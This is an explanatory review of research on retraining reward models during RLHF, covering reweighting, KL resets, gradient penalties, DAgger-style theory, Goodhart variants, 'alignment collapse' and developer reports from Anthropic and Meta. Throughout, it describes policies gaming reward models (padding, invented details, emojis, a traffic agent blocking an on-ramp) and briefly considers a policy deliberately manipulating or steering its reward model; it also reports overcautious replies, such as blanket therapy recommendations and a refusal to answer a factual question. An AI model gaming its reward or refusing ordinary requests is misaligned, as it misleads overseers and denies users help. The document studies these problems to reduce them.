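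*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes this point about the standard practice of rating samples from the latest policy. It proposes sampling from that policy but keeping rare samples at a higher rate than common ones. The rated set then covers both the reward model's errors that the policy has learned to exploit and those that have steered it away from some kinds of answers. Such coverage may be another reason pooling helped Wolf and colleagues, since the older comparisons include kinds of answers that the latest policy no longer produces. The even sample's advantage over an equal number of recent comparisons fits this explanation, though the advantage was small.

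The choice of what to compare with the policy's outputs also matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used control tasks with hand-written rewards instead of language tasks. In one task, a program controls some of the cars on a highway, and the reward is the average speed of traffic. The program learns to block an on-ramp, because cars that can't join the highway can't slow the traffic on it. In each round, a simulated rater compares the program's behavior with a fixed reference policy's. A network then learns a correction to the reward, and the program trains again.

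When the researchers replaced half of these comparisons with pairs from the same trained policy, early results got worse in two of the four tasks and later results got worse in a third. In one task, on pandemic lockdowns, the mixture eventually did better. The results mostly agree with the earlier argument that comparing two outputs with the same flaw can't reveal it. A reference policy that acted at random worked nearly as well as a good one, apparently because it behaved differently from the trained policy. For a summarizer, the reference could be a supervised baseline, whose summaries are much better than random text.

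If the reward model scores a bad summary above a good one, a comparison also doesn't determine whether training should lower the first score or raise the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added terms to the loss that favor lowering the score of the overrated behavior and leave the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. Without these terms, the corrected reward overrated poor actions by the reference policy, and results were worse and less stable in all four tasks. The method suits rewards that are mostly right but too high in places, although it also did well with some that were too low.

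### Reusing old comparisons

When new ratings are too expensive, researchers can reuse old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on reweighted old comparisons. They do this because a reward model of limited size can't match the rater everywhere. It fits best where its training data is densest, which is around the supervised baseline's summaries, and unlimited data from the same baseline wouldn't change that. Reweighting shifts the best fit toward the current policy's summaries.

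The first demonstration used a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and true reward began to fall. After two rounds of reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible result. This required no new ratings because the original data already covered the region the policy was moving toward.

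The main experiments used TL;DR, with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters and about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the baseline. For Pythia policies of 1 billion parameters, the gold reward model scored summaries from standard PPO above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting, averaged over three seeds. Larger Pythia policies and a Qwen policy also improved with reweighting, in a single run each.

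Besides reweighting, the method moves the starting point of the KL penalty to the current policy and resets the value function. To separate these effects, the researchers made single runs with only some of the changes:

| Training method | Preferred to the reference summary |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% |
| Value function reset | 60.0% |
| KL penalty measured from a recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, reweighting once | 68.6% |
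| Full method, reweighting twice | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty, with no change to the reward model, accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The remaining four points are weak evidence for reweighting. Standard PPO scored 64.4% in another of the paper's tests, so single runs of the same method can apparently differ by about four points.

Another method in the same comparison retrained the reward model on the policy's new summaries, using labels it generated itself instead of the rater's. It averaged 57.1% over three seeds, below standard PPO, though its results varied widely. New summaries apparently don't help much without new judgments of them. Ackermann and colleagues did not include a run in which the gold reward model rates new summaries, although this would take little effort in a simulation, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of real retraining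 their method recovers.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a related approach in which the reward model continually adapts to the policy's current responses during PPO. Training was faster and reached a higher true reward than with a frozen reward model.

### Steering the policy instead of the reward model

The result for the moved KL penalty raises the question of how well training can work with a frozen reward model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on TL;DR, again with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each summary's score with the average for several summaries of the same post and so needs no value function. At regular intervals, they reset the reference point of the KL penalty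 to the current policy.

| Policy | Preferred to the reference summary, fixed KL penalty | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In three of four cases, resets alone improved the results by 8 to 16 points, without new ratings or a new reward model.

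In theory, resets should only weaken the penalty. The best policy for the first stage is again proportional to π_start × e^(r/β). The second stage measures its penalty from that policy, so its best policy is proportional to π_start × e^(2r/β), and after i stages the exponent is ir/β. A single run with β divided by i has the same best policy. Yet when the researchers lowered β instead of using resets, no value matched the resets. The difference must therefore come from the path training takes, since real runs never reach the theoretical best policy.

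Their explanation is that some errors in a reward model are narrow spikes, where a slight change in the text greatly changes the score. If true quality changes more gradually, a spike has to be an error. A policy whose summaries fall on a spike has a large gradient, meaning its expected reward changes quickly with small changes to its weights. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the gradient jumped after each reset and shrank as training continued. The reward model's error on the policy's current summaries shrank with it. The reward model was frozen, so the policy must have moved to summaries that the reward model scored more accurately.

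Gao and colleagues left open why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to reduce overoptimization more than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting policy. The effect of resets may help explain this, because resets, like PPO's limit, tie the policy to a recent version of itself.

A more direct method replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues tested this in 2026 on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano as both rater and judge. The judge preferred the answers of a 3-billion-parameter policy to the reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 49.2% with resets. For smaller policies, the gradient penalty's advantage over a KL penalty was only about 1.6 points. The researchers stopped each run according to its win rate, so these figures don't show what longer training would have done.

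Neither method corrects errors in the reward model, and the researchers acknowledge that a policy may settle in a region where the reward barely changes but is wrong. A reward model that gives high scores to invented details in any wording would have such a region, because changing a few words of an embellished summary would hardly change its score. The assumption that true quality changes gradually is also doubtful for summaries, since changing a single word can make a correct summary false.

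*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) also leaves the reward model unchanged, but corrects its scores during training. A separate language model periodically reviews the policy's outputs and their scores, looks for bad behavior that the reward model seems to reward, and writes penalties for it. A judge then applies these penalties to each new output. Policies trained this way performed better than those trained on the reward model alone. The method needs no new comparisons, but it can only penalize flaws that the language model detects, so that model effectively acts as a second rater.

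### Training a new policy on an updated reward model

Even if retraining produces a good policy, the reward model may still be unreliable on summaries unlike those the policy wrote during training. Retraining corrects the reward model on that policy's summaries, and a new policy might write different ones. Developers who want to reuse a reward model to train a larger language model need to know whether it still works.

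In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model trained alongside one policy could be used to train another. They used simple simulated tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged figure learns to run. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, with a simulated rater comparing clips throughout. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights. The new policy often scored much lower on the true reward than the original.

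They also varied how long the original policy trained between batches of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. In HalfCheetah, longer training produced a better original policy but worse new policies, probably because a policy that learns quickly soon produces mostly good clips, so the rater sees few bad or mediocre ones. The reward model then learns to distinguish good running from very good running and gives poor guidance to a policy that is just starting to train. A second, much simpler task didn't show this pattern.

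In that simpler task, the original policy learned to stay in one of two rooms, so the rater saw little of the other. Some reward models mistakenly gave high scores to places in the unfamiliar room, and new policies went there. Averaging five reward models prevented this, because their chance errors rarely coincided. The original policy did equally well with one reward model or five, so its performance did not reveal the problem.

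A new summarizer starts from a supervised baseline, so it should be less vulnerable than a policy that starts at random. Wolf and colleagues in effect tested this by restarting their policy each round. In every round after the first, they trained a new copy of the baseline on a reward model whose newest comparisons came from a different, already trained policy. These copies did better than the first-round policy, even when the reward model was trained on only the latest comparisons. But they all started from the same network, so the result may not carry over to a policy built on another language model.

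Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated McKinney and colleagues' test with their own repaired rewards. New policies with new random seeds came close to the best possible results in the traffic task, the pandemic task and a task on insulin doses for diabetes patients. When the researchers trained these policies for longer than the ones used during the repair, results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, they eventually got worse, because the repair had corrected the reward only for what shorter training could find. The researchers therefore advise training a new policy for about as many steps as the policies used during the repair.

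## Theory: which errors retraining removes

A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of summaries that earlier models wrote, then scores summaries from a policy trained after those comparisons were made. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists it among the method's statistical problems. Retraining reduces the shift by adding the new policy's summaries to the training data.

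### A bound for policies already sampled

Take the squared difference between the score a reward model gives a summary and the score that the raters' choices would imply. Call its average over a set of summaries the error on that set. If a share 1/k of the pooled data comes from one policy, then:

> error on the pool = (1/k) × error on the policy's summaries + (1 − 1/k) × error on the rest
>
> error on the policy's summaries ≤ k × error on the pool

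The second line follows because the error on the rest of the pool can't be negative. Suppose a policy supplied a quarter of the pool, and the error on the whole pool is 0.04, so scores are typically off by 0.2 points. The error on the policy's summaries is then at most 0.16, so their scores are typically off by no more than 0.4 points. The error reaches 0.16 only if the reward model is perfect on the other three quarters.

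If the pool contains no summaries from the policy, there is no bound, and a reward model can be nearly perfect on the baseline's summaries but arbitrarily wrong about the policy's. This is the basic argument for retraining. But pooling more rounds loosens the bound, because after ten equal rounds each policy supplies only a tenth of the data and k has risen to ten.

"Error" here means error on new summaries of the same kind as the training summaries, since a large network can memorize those it trained on. The same two lines apply to comparisons if error is measured between predicted and actual preference rates, but they cover only the kinds of pairs that raters saw.

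The bound also doesn't cover the next policy, which is the one developers want to train, unless that policy stays close to the last one. If the new policy makes no summary more than c times as likely as the old one did, its error is at most c times the old policy's, and so at most ck times the pool's. But training can make a rare summary thousands of times more likely, and a limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent this, because KL divergence is an average.

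A limit on KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee. If no squared error exceeds M, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared error rises by at most M × √(KL/2) from one policy to the next. A step of 0.02 nats can add at most a tenth of M. At 2 nats the bound reaches M, so it no longer rules anything out. The policies that OpenAI trained on its third reward model in 2020 moved between 3.8 and 19 nats from the baseline in a single run. The theory gives no guarantee for steps of that size, so the policies' success must have depended on the reward model generalizing well to summaries it had not seen.

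### Dataset aggregation

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, an algorithm for training programs to copy an expert's actions. Each round consists of running the model, having an expert correct what it does, and retraining it on all the data collected so far.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. At first, the program learned to steer from the images on the screen by copying a person's driving. More laps by the person did not help, because they were nearly identical and never included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the program drove, and the person supplied the correct steering for the situations it got into. After each lap, the program retrained on all the data so far. The kart almost never fell off after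 five rounds, and never after fifteen.

In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, a position that its training data did not contain. DAgger put the program in that position early on, and the program learned to get out.

Small error rates can be misleading. A program that errs once in 1,000 steps in familiar situations would make about one mistake in a 1,000-step task if its mistakes didn't affect later steps. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to situations it wasn't trained on, and it gets nearly every later step wrong. Summarizers trained to imitate reference summaries have a similar problem.

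Ross and colleagues also prove that DAgger eventually works. Each round measures the current model's loss on new data. Retraining on all the data so far limits how often this loss can be high, because examples that earlier models handled badly stay in the training data. For suitable loss functions, the average loss across rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, and the gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds. At least one of the models must do as well as the average, so at least one performs nearly as well as the best model in hindsight on the situations that it creates itself.

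Ross and colleagues did not consider learned rewards, but their argument carries over. The reward model corresponds to the program, the raters correspond to the expert, and the new situations are the summaries that a policy writes after training on the reward model. The proof makes no assumption about where new data come from, so it holds even if, in every round, the policy writes the summaries that the reward model misjudges most.

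The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, for several reasons:

- It applies to at least one reward model in the series, which need not be the last. Developers have to test each one on fresh ratings to find it.
- The gap shrinks only gradually, and four rounds are few.
- The proof requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a loss.
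- A reward model can be accurate on its policy's summaries while the summaries are mediocre, because its errors have steered the policy away from better ones.

### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which matter most for retraining.

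In regressional Goodhart, the score is the true quality plus random noise. Choosing the summaries with the highest scores then also selects for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and centered on zero, then:

> average true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality has a variance of 1 and noise has a variance of 0.25, summaries that score 3 have an average true quality of 2.4, and those that score 5 average 4. The shortfall grows with the score, but higher-scoring summaries are still better on average. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain why the gold score eventually fell in the experiments.

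They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs outside the range where the score and true quality were correlated. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favor length. A policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, even though extra length no longer helps at that point. The hypothetical reward model that learned to reward invented details because it had never seen any fails in the same way.

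*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little warning. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In the first, a model is too simple, or has seen too narrow a range, to capture a relationship that is the same everywhere. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when an instrument measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low above it.

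Fresh ratings help with extremal Goodhart because they cover the very long answers, where the old reward model had to extrapolate, and the new one learns from them that length stops helping. They don't remove the problem of noise. Fresh ratings would show that summaries scoring 3 are worth only 2.4, but the new reward model has noise of its own, and training the next policy selects for that noise. Accordingly, in Gao and colleagues' estimate for several rounds, the rounds change only the part of the formula that they link to extremal Goodhart.

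That result partly restates their assumption that the noise stays the same from round to round. In practice, later reward models usually train on more comparisons, which should reduce the noise. Liu, Shi and Sun show that if the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, training it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. This makes it possible to calculate how uncertain a weight is. If the summaries in each of 100 pairs differ by one unsupported detail, and raters split about evenly, the standard error of the weight on unsupported details is about 0.2. With 10,000 such pairs, it is about 0.02.

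More comparisons of any relevant kind reduce noise, including comparisons of the baseline's own summaries, so retraining has no special advantage for reducing noise. It does have an advantage when the new policy's summaries vary in ways that the old ones did not.

The formula for noise also assumes that very large errors are rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error's distribution determines which form applies. If large errors are much more common than a normal distribution would predict, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent summary. Optimizing for higher scores can then make summaries worse, even when they stay within the range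 of the training data.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two types are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In the causal type, the score depends on something that accompanies quality without producing it. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers that are also long, which leads a policy to add length without information. They expect this to look like noise in their experiments, but retraining should be able to correct it, because raters who see padded answers can judge length and information separately. In the adversarial type, the policy deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues think their models are too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

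### What a single score cannot represent

The guarantee for dataset aggregation compares each model with the best model of the same kind, chosen in hindsight. If even that model is poor, more rounds don't help.

Suppose raters prefer summaries of about 40 words. Each word up to 40 adds 0.1 to a summary's value, and each further word subtracts 0.1. The reward model can't represent this because it multiplies length by a single weight. The baseline writes 20 to 40 words, so the first weight is +0.1, and the policy learns to write 60 words. If developers retrain only on comparisons of summaries with 40 to 60 words, the weight becomes −0.1 and the next policy writes as little as possible. If they pool equal numbers of comparisons from both length ranges, the weight becomes zero, and length no longer affects the reward. None of these reward models leads to 40-word summaries, and more ratings wouldn't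 help. A reward model with a separate learned weight for words beyond 40 would fit the pooled data perfectly.

Real reward models are far more flexible, but they all give each summary a single score. Suppose a third of raters rank three summaries A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best the reward model can do is score all three equally and predict 50% for every pair.

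*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies how such preferences affect repeated training. It analyzes methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and assumes that everyone's preferences are known exactly. In its main model, the policy maximizes its chance of winning against a mixture of its own latest outputs and older ones, minus a KL penalty with strength β.

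If all the comparisons involve the latest policy's outputs and the penalty always refers to the original model, the policy in the A, B, C example never settles when β is below about 0.096. It keeps shifting its preference around the circle. If half of the outputs come from a fixed, even mixture, the threshold falls to about 0.048. If the penalty instead refers to the previous round's policy, the cycling never stops, whatever the value of β. (These values are for a reward between 0 and 1, so they aren't comparable with those in the summarization experiments.)

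The opposite problem arises when preferences are consistent. If each round penalizes divergence from the previous policy, the policy gradually puts all its probability on the output that raters like best. Raters have no reason to object to that output, but the policy has lost its variety. This resembles the loss of variety in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference policy prevents complete collapse, although the policy can still come close to collapsing if β is small.

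Chen and colleagues tested these predictions without training a language model. They calculated the updates exactly for sets of four responses, using human scores from the HelpSteer dataset. Of the sets they kept, 118 had circular preferences and 4,924 had consistent ones. The circular preferences arose because the researchers picked at random which attribute to compare for each pair, so these counts don't measure how often real raters' preferences are circular.

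Their paper also notes that if raters' choices follow the sigmoid formula exactly, some training objectives have the same best solution whichever outputs raters compare, as long as every output has some chance of being included. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, comparisons of the baseline's summaries would then be enough. Retraining on the latest policy's summaries helps because data are limited and models are imperfect.

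Retraining does not remove systematic rater errors, and their effect can grow, because a policy trained on a perfect model of its raters optimizes for their mistakes as well as their good judgment. For example, if raters overlook a type of falsehood that few baseline summaries contain, the error has little effect until a policy learns that such falsehoods earn higher reward.

### How retraining could reinforce an error

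*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining can make errors worse, not just fail to remove them. It treats retraining as a game in which the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. The policy generates text, and the reward model is then trained on ratings of that text. The policy's outputs therefore affect both the scores it gets now and, by changing the reward model, the scores it will get after the next retraining.

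PPO accounts for only the first effect because it treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues calculate the second, which they call the parameter-steering term. It depends on how much one more rating of an output would change the reward model's weights, and on whether that change would raise or lower the policy's scores overall.

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large network, so they use a simpler correction to the reward:

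> correction = −γ × (r − U) × g

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, U is its true value, g measures how strongly a rating of that output would change its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. An underrated summary gets a bonus and an overrated one gets a penalty, which is largest where a rating would change the score most. A policy that plans ahead would avoid the overrated summary even without the penalty, because the next round of ratings will lower its score.

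This explanation fits the simple correction better than the exact term, which favors any output that raises the policy's future scores. A policy could also raise those scores by writing some outputs whose ratings lift the scores of its other, worse outputs. The simple correction doesn't create this incentive because it includes only a rating's effect on the score of the same output. That may make it safer than the exact term it approximates.

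One of the paper's examples helps explain how honest ratings could reinforce an error. The policy's output is a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affect the true value. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50, starting with small random weights on the 47 useless ones. The policy outputs the list that scores highest after a penalty for large numbers, so its output is proportional to the reward model's weights.

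The reward model then learns the true value of that one output. If the output was better than predicted, training raises every weight in proportion to the corresponding number, including the weights on useless numbers that contributed nothing to the output's value. Gauthier and colleagues prove for this idealized case that the useless weights always keep the same size relative to the useful ones, and that the policy settles on an output worse than the best one available. They call this failure alignment collapse.

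The example is extreme because the policy produces only one output per round, so there is nothing to compare it with. If it produced several different outputs, some would have larger useless numbers without being better, and the ratings would show that these numbers don't matter.

### Tests of the correction

The main toy experiment used lists of ten numbers. One list had the highest value, and value fell quickly with distance from it. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy trained for 15 steps, and the reward model received five new outputs with their true values and trained on only the latest 50 outputs. With ordinary retraining, the policy first moved toward the best list and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true values, the policy reached the best list. The results held across five random seeds.

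Without the correction, a reward model with 256 units per layer instead of 32 mostly avoided the collapse. So did keeping all past outputs, even with the small network. Keeping only the latest 500, which cover the last 100 of the 4,000 rounds, did not reliably help. These results agree with the theory of dataset aggregation, which requires a model that can represent the raters' judgments and a pool that retains all earlier outputs. They also suggest that the theory can be useful where its assumptions fail, since Gauthier and colleagues checked the small network's loss at 81 points in training and found that it was not convex at any of them.

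They then tested the correction on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, over 500 rounds with one request each. In every round, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the starting model, acting as the rater, compared this answer with one of its own. The reward model, a smaller network called DeBERTa, learned from the result. They updated only its final layer and stored no earlier comparisons.

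Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that consults the rater | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction that estimates the error | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

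The version that consults the rater had much more information than ordinary retraining, which used one judgment per round. It also used the rater's view of all eight answers when choosing among them. Developers with that many ratings could simply train on the answer that the raters liked best. The rater was also unusual because it preferred answers that the starting model would have been likely to write. Penalizing answers that the reward model overrated compared with this rater may therefore have worked much like a KL penalty. For these reasons, the gain doesn't show that steering was the problem.

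Some of the wins also came from caution. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, the policy with ordinary retraining answered about 2%, while the corrected policy replied that it could not provide that information. Such a reply could win because the judge had instructions to penalize confident false statements. But the corrected policy also failed to identify the United Arab Emirates from an easy description, while the other policy succeeded.

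The second version is more practical because it needs no extra ratings. It estimates the reward model's error from how the model changed in its latest retraining. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score relative to the alternative, the answer was probably overrated and may still be. These estimates had the right sign about 93% of the time. The improvement was small, however, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. With each tie counted as half a win, this version won 52.5% of comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029; the two-sided value is 0.057. Each method had a single training run.

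All the published comparisons are between policies trained with retrained reward models. They include neither the starting model nor a policy trained on a frozen reward model, so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining did any harm in the language-model test. The evidence for alignment collapse itself comes from the toy problems.

### Pooled data and human raters

Summarization projects differ from these tests in the conditions that mattered most. OpenAI pooled its comparisons, adjusted the whole network, and had raters compare many of a policy's summaries with references or other models' output. Alignment collapse is therefore a plausible risk for developers who discard old comparisons or use a small reward model, but no experiment has shown it in a summarizer trained on pooled comparisons.

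A convincing test would first have to produce the collapse under realistic conditions, with a fully trained reward model, pooled comparisons and a gold reward model to track true quality each round. Ordinary retraining and the correction would each need several runs, with the same number of ratings for both. Both would also need a KL penalty, since it might prevent the collapse on its own.

The practical version of the correction would also need changes, because it assumes that each reward model is only a small update of the previous one. In batched training, developers often start each reward model afresh with a new random head, so a summary's score can drop for reasons unrelated to the new ratings. Averaging several reward models per round would reduce this noise but take more compute. The correction also assumes that human raters are right. If they overlook invented details, retraining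 can raise the scores of summaries that contain them, and the correction would then encourage the policy to write more such summaries.

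## What developers report from repeated retraining

Companies that build chat assistants have retrained their reward models for years, with summarization as one task among many. When Wolf and colleagues ran their simulated rounds, they described the practice as widespread in industry, although it was still uncertain whether it cures overoptimization. The companies' reports show that repeated retraining is feasible on a large scale and that it can fail with real users in particular ways. They rarely show what caused an improvement, because developers usually change the data, the models and the training methods at the same time.

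### Weekly updates at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained at Anthropic. Raters held open-ended conversations with it, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one.

The researchers tested how far they could trust a reward model by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's replies. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, probably because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. The test can't detect errors that both reward models share.

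Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of data at high scores. Raters had seen few replies as good as those a well-trained policy writes, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn how to rank them. To collect more, they had raters compare replies from the best policies available and retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, roughly once a week for about five weeks. They called this schedule online, but each policy trained against a finished reward model, which avoids much of the trouble that Ziegler and colleagues had in 2019. They also showed raters replies from several policies at once, because reinforcement learning makes a single policy's replies less varied.

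| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Picks by an earlier reward model, mostly best-of-16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated about weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to the replies getting better and so harder to tell apart. The final reward model had also trained on the fewest comparisons of replies from the weekly policies, which may explain part of the drop.

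They then ran an experiment close to the one missing from OpenAI's work on summaries. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies and another on the same number drawn equally from all three sources. When they trained a policy against each with identical settings, raters clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. More data therefore can't explain the advantage. The KL penalty probably can't either, since its β was only 0.001. A policy 100 nats from its starting point, farther than these policies usually moved, would lose only a tenth of a point of reward.

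The experiment had only one training run of each kind, and a third of the mixed data came from best-of-n picks, so it doesn't show how much the weekly policies' replies contributed. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their raters improved over the project. If so, the later comparisons may have helped partly because people had judged them more carefully.

Another part of the project shows that fresh ratings have to include good replies to harmful requests. To find harmful behavior, the researchers had asked raters to provoke the assistant and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. Conversations became more harmful as they went on, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Many early policies learned one exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers reduced the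 problem by training on more ordinary requests. They recommended that raters in future work pick the best reply.

Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on a mixture of their own comparisons and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. These models predicted both kinds of comparison as well as models trained on only one kind. They did not run the same test on a policy that writes summaries.

### Llama 2

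Meta followed a similar routine for the chat model it describes in *Llama 2* (2023). Raters supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, about 22 times as many as OpenAI used for its final reward model for summaries. Meta trained five successive versions of the policy. Before each new version, it collected comparisons of replies from the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on replies unlike those in its training data.

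Raters wrote their own requests and compared replies from two variants of the model. Meta also included the previous version with the new one in the next batch, so it could use the same ratings to compare the two versions. Comparing old and new replies can also reveal a flaw that all the new version's replies share.

The final reward model for helpfulness predicted 63.2% of raters' choices on held-out comparisons from Meta's batches. Its accuracy was 80.7% when raters had called one reply significantly better, and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Meta argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy. It also expected any gain in the reward model's accuracy to improve the policy directly if nothing else changed, but later studies of chat models found a much weaker connection between the two.

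Retraining the reward model didn't prevent the policy from losing skills. Meta trained early versions of the policy to imitate best-of-n picks. Version 3 learned only from version 2's replies, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta reports that adding the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data solved the problem, but it gives no figures. Pooling old and new data seems to help the policy as well as the reward model.

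To check for overoptimization, Meta compared its reward model's scores with those of a more general one trained on public comparisons. It found no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. But Meta had also trained its own reward model partly on public comparisons, so the two models may have shared some errors.

The final policy's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. It was larger with Meta's reward models than with GPT-4, which preferred the policy more than 60% of the time. On about 4,000 other prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5%, with ties on the rest. The different prompts may explain part of this gap, but a reward model is a poor judge of a policy trained to score well on it.

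### Fifteen versions of a chat product

Meta was still collecting human comparisons for each new version in 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the developers sampled recent conversations, had trained raters compare how engaging the replies were, and added the results to the reward model's training data. They then trained a new policy and tested each public version on randomly chosen users for seven days.

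The paper gives direct evidence of how quickly a reward model can go out of date. The table shows four reward models' accuracy on comparisons of replies in existing conversations. Each model was trained on all the data up to the date given.

| Trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
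| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On comparisons that raters made while chatting with the model, September's reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch but only 50.0% to 51.3% on later ones. Left unchanged, it would have done little better than guessing in October. Adding a new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, with little or no loss on older ones. Nie and colleagues credit this stability partly to keeping the raters' guidelines nearly constant.

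The drop could have causes other than the policy's new replies, since the users' requests and the product's features also changed. It is also unclear from the description of these tests whether the developers trained on the test comparisons. If they did, memorization could explain some of the gain on each new batch.

A further experiment suggests that ordinary accuracy tests can understate how much a reward model has learned. Three raters judged each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on one randomly chosen rating per pair. Training raised its accuracy on other single ratings only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but on pairs where all three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Tests on single ratings may therefore understate the gain from a round of retraining.

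Frequent retraining did not prevent overoptimization. On users' conversations, the reward model scored replies from version 12 of Meta's chat model higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal testers' conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12, active users used the model 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis than earlier versions.

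The developers responded by treating an unusually high score as a warning. They now keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65% and aim for 60%, which amounts to stopping each round early. Use began rising again with the next three versions. However, the developers had also changed the raters' guidelines and the training data, so the limit may not fully explain the recovery.

Some bad habits came from the prompts rather than the reward model. In one test, the developers removed every emoji from replies before scoring them, so the reward model could not reward emojis. The policy still went from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Retraining the reward model would not have corrected this, so the developers began cleaning the conversations used as prompts.

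They also tested the effect of fresh prompts separately. They trained two policies from the same starting network, one on conversations with the latest released model and the other on conversations with older models. Training on the fresh conversations increased the amount of use among active users by 10.6%. This is one of the few controlled comparisons in a developer's report, but it varied the prompts used to train the policy, not the ratings.

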